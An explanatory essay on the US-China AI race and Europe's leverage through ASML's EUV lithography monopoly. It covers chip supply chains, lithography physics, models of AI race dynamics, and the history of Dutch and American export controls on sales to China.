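# The US-China AI Race and Europe's Control of Chipmaking Equipment

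## How AI depends on chips, and how ASML became the only maker of EUV machines

Large AI models run on specialised computer chips, and no country makes those chips alone. US and Chinese companies develop nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Europe has few of these models and about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power. But only ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven, can build the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. These machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

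The monopoly has put the Netherlands between the US and China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and later also restricted some older models. In 2026, the US Congress has been considering the MATCH Act, which would go further. In Europe, ASML has raised hopes that the region might still have a say in how AI develops, despite having no leading AI companies. Whether those hopes are justified depends partly on how the monopoly came about and how much of an EUV machine is European.

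Training an AI model consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips are logic chips that do many of these multiplications at once. The industry calls this capacity "compute" and measures it in chips or in gigawatts of data-centre power. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and more of them fit on the same area of silicon. Printing smaller transistors therefore yields more compute per chip and per watt, which is why a maker of printing machines matters to AI.

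### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its AI accelerators in California. It accounted for 92 per cent of the discrete graphics processors shipped in the third quarter of 2025 and, by one market estimate, receives around 80 per cent of all revenue from AI chips for data centres. *Study on the EU's critical digital capacities deployment beyond 2027* (Izsak, Simmonds and colleagues, 2026), which the consultancy Technopolis Group carried out for the European Commission, cites both figures.

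Chip designers use electronic design automation software because a chip can have billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand. Three suppliers held over 75 per cent of the market for this software in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on a planned revision of the EU's chip law. Two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. The third, Siemens EDA, belongs to a German group, but it grew out of the American firm Mentor Graphics and still sells largely US-origin intellectual property, which leaves it exposed to American export controls. The Commission cites an estimate that design accounts for more than half of the value added in the semiconductor chain, and no EU company is among the forty largest firms that design chips without making them.

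A mask maker then turns the design into masks, the master patterns for printing. Japan's AGC and HOYA supply about 93 per cent of the blank plates for EUV masks, and Japanese firms make about 90 per cent of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the silicon wafer. China's strength is in raw materials. It produces around 79 per cent of the world's germanium and supplies all of the EU's heavy rare earths, as Izsak and colleagues note. Rare earths go into the strong magnets that precision machinery needs.

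In a chip factory, or fab, a lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist. The light hardens or softens the coating, a wash removes the soft parts, and etching cuts the pattern into the material underneath. The fab repeats these steps layer after layer. ASML's most advanced machines print the finest patterns, using mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Other machines deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. According to the European Commission, American firms have about 40 per cent of the broader market for wafer-processing equipment, ahead of Japanese firms with 28 per cent and South Korean firms with 24 per cent.

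The fab is most likely in Taiwan. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and in 2023 Taiwan had 77 per cent of the world's foundry capacity for the 7-nanometre generation and below. South Korea had the rest. A new leading-edge fab can cost 20 to 30 billion dollars, which keeps most newcomers out. The EU has no open foundry that can make chips below 10 nanometres. Intel runs an advanced line at Leixlip in Ireland that can process about 35,000 wafers a month, but uses it for its own products.

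Packaging plants mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor, because slow access to data would waste its speed. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production of this memory, and Europe has no significant memory production. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes about 95 per cent of the insulating film in the layered base on which advanced processors sit. The finished accelerators go into servers, mostly in data centres run by American companies. Even in Europe, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly 70 per cent of the cloud market, according to Izsak and colleagues, while the combined share of European providers there fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to about 15 per cent.

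Europe's share of the world market varies a good deal along this chain. The Science Talk's *Europe's AI Value Chain Position* (2026), a commentary on the Technopolis study, cites the study for the following 2023 shares.

| Step | Europe's share of the world market | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | under 5% | stable |
| Equipment for making AI chips | over 15% (80–90% in EUV lithography) | rising |
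| AI chip design | under 2% | falling |
| AI chip manufacturing | under 5% | stable |
| Cloud infrastructure and supercomputers | under 5% | stable |
| Foundation models | 5–15% | rising |
| AI applications | 5–15% | rising |
| AI services | 5–15% | rising |

The EUV figure cannot be right. ASML is the only supplier, so Europe's share of that market is effectively 100 per cent, as IO+'s *Europe has 10% of the chip market* reports. A range of 80 to 90 per cent would fit lithography as a whole, including older machines. *Europe's invisible hand in the chip race* (Schaefer, 2026) gives ASML about 80 per cent of that wider market, and the European Commission gives EU-based suppliers about 92 per cent. The Commission also puts the EU's share of the broader equipment market in single digits, which fits the table's "over 15%" only if the Commission's count excludes lithography. The manufacturing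 row covers AI chips. Europe's share of world output is somewhat higher for chips of all kinds, but *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine Its Own Chip Strategy* (Soares, 2026) still puts it below 10 per cent.

These corrections do not change the general picture, which the expert survey in the Technopolis study also supports. For microelectronics, the experts rated the EU's dependence on others as high in five of eight categories, and others' dependence on the EU as high in two. For AI, they found no category in which others depend heavily on Europe. The study's list of what the rest of the world needs from the EU includes ASML and its EUV machines, along with items such as power semiconductors, automotive chips and industrial robots.

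### Why the wavelength matters

Light spreads at edges, and a projected pattern blurs when its lines come too close together. The limit follows a simple rule:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

"Feature" here means half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus onto the wafer. It equals the refractive index of the material between the optics and the wafer, multiplied by the sine of the cone's half-angle, so it cannot exceed 1 in air or vacuum. The factor k1 covers everything else, including mask shape, illumination angle and photoresist chemistry. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of repeating lines.

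The generation of machines before EUV uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The most advanced of these, immersion DUV machines, have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33, and the newest machines, called High-NA, have a numerical aperture of 0.55.

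| Machine | Wavelength / aperture | Limit at k1 = 0.25 | ASML's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 / 1.35 = 143 nm | 35.7 nm | 38 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 / 0.33 = 40.9 nm | 10.2 nm | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 / 0.55 = 24.5 nm | 6.1 nm | 8 nm |

The move to EUV cut the wavelength by a factor of 14, but the numerical aperture also fell by a factor of 4 because EUV optics cannot use water or lenses. Resolution therefore improved by a factor of about 3.5. High-NA machines improve on standard EUV machines by a factor of 1.67 in each direction, which in principle allows 2.8 times as many features in the same area. The machines' resolution ratings imply a k1 of about 0.27 for immersion DUV, which leaves almost nothing to gain from a single exposure, and about 0.32 for EUV, which leaves slightly more room.

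None of these numbers match the names of chip generations. The European Commission points out that a name such as "3-nanometre" identifies a generation of manufacturing process and no longer gives the size of any particular part of the transistor.

Chipmakers can print denser patterns with a given machine in two ways. One is to lower k1 through optical proximity correction, in which engineers distort the mask so that printing errors turn the pattern back into the intended one. This takes a great deal of calculation. ASML (2026) reports that it has used AI for this correction for more than a decade and is now developing the technique further with the French AI company Mistral. The other way is multi-patterning, in which the fab builds up one dense layer from several coarser patterns. With it, immersion DUV can reach roughly the 7-nanometre generation. The extra exposures take machine time,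 though, and each must line up with the last. Overlay, the precision of that alignment in nanometres, therefore matters almost as much as resolution in an older machine, and governments later used it to decide which DUV models needed an export licence.

High-NA machines spare chipmakers some of this repetition, but their images stay sharp over only about a third of the depth, because that depth shrinks with the square of the aperture. The wafer must therefore be flatter and the photoresist thinner. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) reports that ten of these machines were running at four customers in September 2026, with three more being shipped or installed. *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July Intel became the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with one. Huang thinks the added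 cost now holds back adoption more than the optics do.

### Light from tin droplets

No lamp or ordinary laser gives off enough light at 13.5 nanometres to run a factory, so ASML's machines make it from tin. A nozzle shoots tiny molten droplets through a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma at about 220,000 degrees Celsius, which emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. *Challenges to Chokepoints* gives these figures. Its author, Dylan, is a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute who interviewed former American and Dutch officials about ASML. Each light source has more than 450,000 components. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds it with Trumpf, which supplies the laser.

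Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and every optical element, including the mask, has to be a mirror. An ordinary polished surface reflects very little EUV light, so Zeiss coats its mirrors with a stack of alternating layers, each only a few nanometres thick. Each boundary between layers reflects a little of the light, and Zeiss chooses the spacing so that these reflections arrive in step and add up.

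Even so, a mirror of this kind reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. If too little light reaches the wafer, each exposure takes too long, and a slow machine is of little use to a fab even if it prints very fine lines. This is why weak light sources held EUV back for years.

Replacing a worn part is hard too. ASML posts its own engineers at customers' fabs, and people can learn some jobs, such as renewing the wiring around the tin nozzle, only by doing them. A customer that buys a machine therefore keeps needing repairs, calibration, spare parts and software updates. By restricting these services, a government could limit what a chipmaker does with machines it already has.

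### How the monopoly arose

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between the electronics company Philips and ASM International, a Dutch maker of chip equipment. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs helped arrange the venture, and government subsidies paid for around half of ASML's research budget in the early years, according to Dylan, whose account draws partly on a history of the company by the journalist Marc Hijink. ASML looked unlikely to dominate the lithography market, which two Japanese camera makers, Nikon and Canon, were taking from the American firms that had created it.

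Research on EUV started outside ASML. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected some of the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. In the United States, the national laboratories took up the work with money from the Department of Energy, which Congress cut in 1996. Intel needed a successor to deep ultraviolet for its future chips, so it formed a consortium of chipmakers, EUV LLC, which paid the laboratories to continue.

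The consortium needed a company that could turn the research into a product. ASML had begun to invest in EUV at about the same time and had set up its own research programme, Euclides, with the German company Zeiss in 1998. Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, was already a member of the consortium. Nikon and Canon were the strongest manufacturers, but trade tensions with Japan kept them out. Intel wanted more than one future supplier and supported a merger with Euclides. The merger went ahead in 1999, and ASML received a licence to manufacture EUV machines.

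Two years later ASML bought Silicon Valley Group and so gained the second licence. Intel had backed the merger to have a choice of suppliers, but the deal left ASML as the only lithography company in the world with access to the American patents.

This did not yet give ASML a monopoly on a working product. Nikon built experimental EUV machines during the 2000s and later gave up, so the exclusion of the Japanese companies cannot fully explain ASML's position. Money and persistence also mattered. EUV cost an estimated tens of billions of dollars to develop, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped pay for it by buying shares in ASML and funding some of its research. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, largely because the weak light source was delaying everything else. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume production only in the late 2010s, about twenty years after the merger with the American consortium.

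ASML's EUV machines are Dutch but contain a lot of American technology. ASML makes them under the licence from the US Department of Energy. Its largest research base outside Europe is the former Silicon Valley Group site in Wilton, Connecticut. The light source comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, and the electron-beam tools that find defects at this scale come from another in San Jose. The electronics rely on chips that American companies designed with American software. The patents probably matter least today, since those filed in the 1990s have expired after twenty years, while every new machine still relies on the American components and software.

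ASML's purchases in 2001 and 2013 secured its lead over Nikon and Canon. They also gave the US government a legal basis for controlling what ASML sells and to whom, through two American export rules. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under US controls once its share of American content exceeds a set threshold. The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. ASML's history supports the view of Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, that the monopoly is Dutch in corporate terms and transatlantic in its technology.

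### Chokepoints and leverage

"Chokepoint" and "leverage" are both common terms in the European debate, and commentators often confuse them. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that has one or very few suppliers and that buyers cannot soon replace or bypass. Leverage is a state's ability to change another state's decisions by threatening to withhold something it needs.

EUV lithography is a chokepoint because it has a single supplier, and a competitor would have to repeat decades of work with Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer or with equally capable partners. The best-known alternative is nanoimprint, in which a stamp presses the pattern into the wafer. Canon has pursued it for years but has not solved the problem of stamps wearing out. Immersion DUV is a weaker chokepoint because Nikon still makes the machines, though ASML dominates that market too.

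Demand has strengthened ASML's position as the only maker of EUV machines. The company builds around 70 of them a year, and *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) described customers trying to secure orders for 2030 because they expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has himself asked whether the company will be the bottleneck, and answered that the bottleneck extends along the whole supply chain, from equipment to energy (IO+, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*).

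The theory behind the talk of leverage comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 paper by the US-based political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. *Weaponized Interdependence* argues that users tend to join the hubs that already have the most users, so payments, data or production come to run through a few central points. In this account, a state can use such a hub to watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or to cut others off (the chokepoint effect), but only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and the institutions to use that power.

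One of their main cases, SWIFT, closely resembles ASML. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that runs the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks, as an EU regulation required. Much of the pressure to do so came from Washington, where members of Congress had already moved to impose sanctions on SWIFT itself.

Dylan draws three conditions from the theory for a middle power, meaning a state with substantial economic or technical strength but no lead in frontier AI. It must control something that a leading power cannot easily replace. Cutting off access must hurt the leading power more than it hurts the middle power. The middle power must also be able to withstand retaliation long enough for the pressure to have an effect, whether that retaliation comes in the same industry or in another field such as finance or defence.

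ASML satisfies the first condition but makes the second doubtful. Its customers are almost all in Asia and the United States. Casteels notes that Europe provided less than 1 per cent of its revenue of more than 32 billion euros in 2025, and in September 2026 the company said it had sold "absolutely nothing" there that year (Shilov, 2026, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*). A Dutch embargo on American and Taiwanese chipmakers would enormously damage the AI industry. It would also end most of ASML's business and that of its suppliers, which are mainly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU and sold ASML 16 billion euros' worth of goods and services in 2024. The third condition looks even harder to meet, since the United States could respond by cutting off the light sources ASML gets from San Diego.

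Chokepoints are common in the chip industry. Zeiss has one in mirrors, HOYA and AGC in mask blanks, and Ajinomoto in insulating film. A chokepoint does not necessarily give its holder power over everyone else, because the holders need one another's products and a threat from any of them invites a threat in return. If every chokepoint did, Japan, where HOYA, AGC and Ajinomoto are based, would be among the strongest players in AI.

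Japan once tried to use its supply of chipmaking materials as leverage. In July 2019, during a dispute over South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing for photoresist and two other materials that Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea did not give way. It complained to the World Trade Organization and funded domestic substitutes. Japan lifted the measures in 2023, after a new South Korean government had proposed a settlement of the labour dispute for reasons that went well beyond chips. The episode is hard to read as a clear success for leverage, even though Japan had a market share of around 90 per cent.

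Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the think tank Bruegel argue that if Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines from China, that need gives Europe leverage. Casteels accepts the logic but objects that export control is a national power under EU law, so the leverage belongs to the Dutch government, not Europe. He adds that the Netherlands has fewer substitutes for American markets and components than the United States has for Dutch consent. This is a judgement about relative need, which ASML's market share cannot settle. It would take evidence from negotiations that Washington or Beijing decided something differently for fear of losing access to ASML's machines.

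ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The ban on exporting them there is meant to deny China a capability. It can do that without changing any of China's decisions, but it can also prompt new ones, such as spending heavily on Chinese lithography.

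## How AI came to be described as a race between the United States and China, 2017–2022

Much of the American case for denying China advanced chipmaking machines rests on the idea that the two countries are racing to build the best AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history published in 2026, traces American fears of losing such a race back to 2017, when China's government released a national plan for AI.

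### China's plan and Lee's two superpowers

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. American readers could read it in English within two weeks, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage". Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some areas by 2025. By 2030, China was to become the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

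The 2030 goal drew the most attention abroad, but it concerned the strength of a whole industry and named no single invention that would decide the contest. The State Council also wanted AI for factories, hospitals, elderly care, national defence and the early detection of threats to social stability. It admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. It called for safety assessments and ethical rules by 2025, and left the choice of technologies largely to companies. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Xi Jinping raised the political stakes at a study session in October 2018, when he ordered China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*,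 2025).

Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* (2018) popularised the idea that only the United States and China mattered in AI. Lee had run Google's business in China and by then managed a venture fund that invested in Chinese AI companies, so he had a financial stake in his optimistic story. He wrote that China woke up to AI in May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Lee compared the shock to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

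Lee thought researchers had already made the main discoveries in deep learning, and that what remained was to apply them. He thought this favoured China, which had hard-driving entrepreneurs, an eager government and a lot of data. Once a country had enough computing power and competent engineers, he argued, the quantity of data would be decisive. He put the United States ahead by 90 to 10 in autonomous machines such as self-driving cars, but expected China to draw level within five years. In face and speech recognition, he put China already ahead by 60 to 40. All seven companies he regarded as AI giants were American or Chinese.

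Even so, Lee did not want a race. He warned that people who talk of one treat each country's gain as the other's loss. He was more worried about unemployment, and proposed that governments pay a stipend to people who do care work, serve their communities or study.

Others doubted that the race would have only two contestants. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted many AI arms races among many countries because AI, unlike battleships or nuclear weapons, is software with broad uses. Neither this forecast nor Lee's gave chips the importance they later acquired.

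### The American commission of 2021

Hardware was much more prominent in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up in 2018. The commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that it must win the AI competition with China. They considered China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications.

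The commission asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing in the United States. It noted that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. It also wanted a technology council in the White House, chaired by the vice president.

NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* called the United States and China "the world's two AI leaders" and said China had a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States within a decade. But it also described research and business links between the two countries as often mutually beneficial. It recommended "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors rather than cutting all ties, along with a regular high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies.

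The advice in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) that mattered most for Europe was on export controls. The commission expected controls on algorithms to fail because they were already widely available, and it feared that sweeping controls on chips would hurt American companies. It therefore recommended controls on a few machines that only the United States and close allies make, above all lithography machines. It wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse by default to license exports to China of EUV and immersion DUV machines, as well as EUV components such as mirrors and light sources. The goal was to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. The commission also expected such controls to complicate repairs in Chinese fabs.

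NSCAI also urged allies to pass laws that would let them impose export controls independently. Many of them left such decisions to the EU or to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* stated openly that controls should slow competitors' efforts to build their own industries, as well as keep sensitive equipment from them.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them. Transformer links Jason Matheny, among others, to the preparation of these rules. Matheny had worked at the NSCAI.

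Many of those who promoted the race description stood to gain from it, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but does not make them false. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions in government funding. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Both examples come from a Transformer article based on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a long-standing critic of race talk.

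### A model of a race

Researchers had begun to study AI races in the abstract several years earlier. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
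- Precautions cost speed, so a team's speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures the enmity between the teams.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up:

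winner's safety = gap in capability / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, and each values the other's success half as much as its own, so e = 0.5. The capability gap is 0.2, so A's safety level is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

If A raised its safety level above 0.4, B would overtake it. At 0.4, A's speed is also 0.4, and B can beat that only by lowering its own safety level below 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. If B stays behind, A succeeds with probability 0.4, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B, so B has no reason to overtake. But if A raised its safety level to 0.5, B could win with a safety level of just under 0.3, which it would prefer to the 0.25 it would get by staying behind.

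Armstrong and colleagues did not include a supplier, but one is easy to add to their formula. The supplier would be a company that sells both teams a machine they need and can reduce a team's capability by withholding it.

| What the supplier does | Capability of A and B | Gap | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Takes 0.2 from B | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
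| Takes 0.2 from A | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Takes 0.2 from both | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Halves both | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Slowing B, the team that is behind, makes the race much safer because the leader can then take more precautions. Even B's expected payoff rises, from 0.2 to 0.4. Slowing the leader is dangerous because it brings the teams level. Slowing both teams by the same amount changes nothing, but halving both teams' speed makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the gap.

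The benefit of slowing B depends on how B reacts. If the restriction doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, the winner's safety falls back to 0.4 / 1 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster returns to 60 per cent. B might also build its own version of the machine, which would close the gap again.

Instead of cutting B's supply unconditionally, which is denial, the supplier could use leverage by threatening to take 0.2 from B only if B's safety level fell below 0.8. B would then have as little to gain from overtaking as if it had already lost the machine, so A could again choose a safety level of 0.8. The threat would work only if B believed it and the supplier could check B's safety level.

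The model leaves out time, so it doesn't account for how safety researchers could use a delay that slowed both teams equally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances. Evenly matched firms may both pause when their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, and race when it is far more capable. Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pausing.

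Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. If capability and safety matter about equally and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster for two teams is 67 per cent when everyone's capability is public, but 50 per cent when no team knows any capability, including its own. With five teams and public capabilities, it rises to 83 per cent. Secrecy may lower the pressure to cut corners, but it also makes an agreement hard to trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews such models, reports that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to maintain mutual restraint.

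The original model was about development teams. By 2022 researchers were applying the same reasoning to governments. For example, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states that can each cut corners on safety to deploy a technology first.

### Can talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised the best-known early objection to describing AI development as a race. They wrote it in November 2017, four months after China published its plan. They accepted that conditions had changed, with companies competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China announcing ambitious goals. But they argued that talk of a race was itself a risk, because people who believe they are in one have a reason to skimp on safety and regulation and to see a rival's progress as a threat. They asked AI researchers to look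 for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

There is a precedent from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. It then built about a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway, and the Soviet Union expanded its own arsenal.

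The AI documents show how something similar could happen. The State Council justified its plan partly by citing the AI strategies of "the world's major developed countries", and the NSCAI then justified its proposals by citing China's plans.

The reply is that a real rival does not go away because people stop talking about it. If China is trying to overtake the United States, American restraint might give it the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this view as a prisoner's dilemma before disputing it. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Changing how people describe the situation would not help much in that case.

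The objection is stronger if each side would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same, because expectations then decide the outcome and talk can change them. Whether that is the case may depend on how dangerous unsafe development is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a game in which two developers can each be safe or unsafe. Each gets 59 points if both are safe and 68 if both are unsafe. If only one is safe, it gets 5.4 and the unsafe one gets 121.6. But unsafe developers lose everything if there is a disaster, so their expected score is their points multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

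If the risk of disaster is below about 13 per cent, both developers do better when both are unsafe. Between 13 and 51 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 51 and 92 per cent, each developer does best by matching what it expects the other to do, and above that, safety is always the better choice. These thresholds come from invented payoffs, so they cannot show which game the United States and China are playing. They do show that people who agree about China's ambitions can still disagree about describing AI as a race, because they may have different views of the danger.

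Racing also does not remove the risk of losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that at most one side can win, and that it might not be the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a more radical version of the objection, that the race began as a fiction because "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win".

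### Five tests of the race description

Whether the United States and China are in a two-player race is partly a question of fact. The description is fair to the extent that five statements are true:

1. The two leaders are close together and well ahead of everyone else. This requires comparing their models and compute with each other's and with those of the next country. A very large gap between the leaders would leave little to race for, and a third country close behind would make it a race among three.
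2. They seek the same thing. Both might want to "lead in AI" and mean different things by it. Budgets and the products that companies actually build are better evidence of aims than speeches are.
3. Being first brings a lasting advantage. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the first successful AI ends the contest. If the loser can catch up within months by copying, buying or rediscovering what the winner did, finishing first is worth much less.
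4. Each speeds up in response to the other. It is not enough that both are moving fast, since the hope of profit could explain that too. The evidence has to include decisions that a government or company would have made differently without its foreign rival.
5. No third party can change the outcome. A supplier that could slow either side, like the one in the example above, would be a player too. Holding a chokepoint would not be enough by itself.

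## How the Netherlands came to restrict ASML's sales to China, 2018–2024

ASML is the most obvious third party that could change the outcome of a race between the United States and China, because it sells machines to chipmakers on both sides, and a side that lost access to them would slow down. The Dutch government stopped EUV exports to China in 2019, and in 2023 and 2024 it introduced licence requirements for exports of ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines. The United States had pressed for these restrictions, and for ten months it imposed its own control on Dutch machines.

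### The EUV licence

In late 2017 the US National Security Council warned President Trump that China might build a national 5G mobile network before the United States did. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, a commentary from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, traces American concern about ASML to this warning. In 2018 American officials began lobbying the Dutch government to revoke ASML's licences to export its most advanced machines.

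The Dutch government needed no new law to block EUV sales to China, because EU exporters already needed a licence for any lithography machine with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. In 2018 the government licensed the sale of one EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The licence expired, the government did not renew it, and the machine was never shipped. Casteels describes this as a withdrawal and dates it to 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House.

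Unlike this first step, the later ones were set out in published rules, which show what each government controlled and from what date.

### How American rules reach Dutch machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out two main ways a machine built in Veldhoven can fall under these controls.

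The de minimis rule depends on the value of the American content:

American share = value of controlled American content / total value of the machine

"Controlled" content means American parts and software that would themselves need a licence for the destination. The usual threshold is 25 per cent, including for China, but it is 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and zero for certain products. For example, a machine that sells for 50 million euros and contains 5 million euros' worth of controlled American parts has a share of 10 per cent, which is below the usual threshold for China.

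| Threshold | American content allowed | Does the machine fall under American controls? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | up to €12.5 million | No |
| 0% | none | Yes |

Under a 25 per cent threshold, a manufacturer whose machine is 30 per cent American can avoid American controls by replacing a few parts, but under a zero threshold it would have to replace every American part. Whether the sale of a controlled machine needs a licence also depends on the type of machine, the destination and sometimes the buyer or the use.

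The foreign direct product rule concerns production methods, so it can cover a machine with no American parts. It is a family of rules, each with two conditions. The product must have a specified link to American technology or software, such as coming from a factory whose essential equipment depends on them. It must also be going to a particular country, customer or use. In 2020 the United States used one of these rules to stop the Taiwanese foundry TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Dutch officials therefore knew what the rule could do when talks about DUV machines began in 2022.

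### From the American controls to the Dutch rule, 2022–2023

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips and of 11 types of American equipment for making them. It also restricted the support that Americans could give to advanced Chinese fabs. According to Dylan, whose study of the negotiations draws on interviews with former officials, American toolmakers lost business, Lam Research most of all. ASML could still sell immersion DUV machines to China.

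Many American companies objected that controls would hurt them and achieve little unless allies joined, because foreign competitors would make the sales instead or redesign their products to avoid American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was acting ahead of an expected agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so an agreement was unlikely. The Biden administration turned directly to the Netherlands and Japan, home to the only two makers of immersion lithography machines, ASML and Nikon.

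In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal, which the governments did not publish. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that parts of it might never be made public. For example, the Dutch could quietly switch from judging certain export licence applications case by case to presuming they should be denied.

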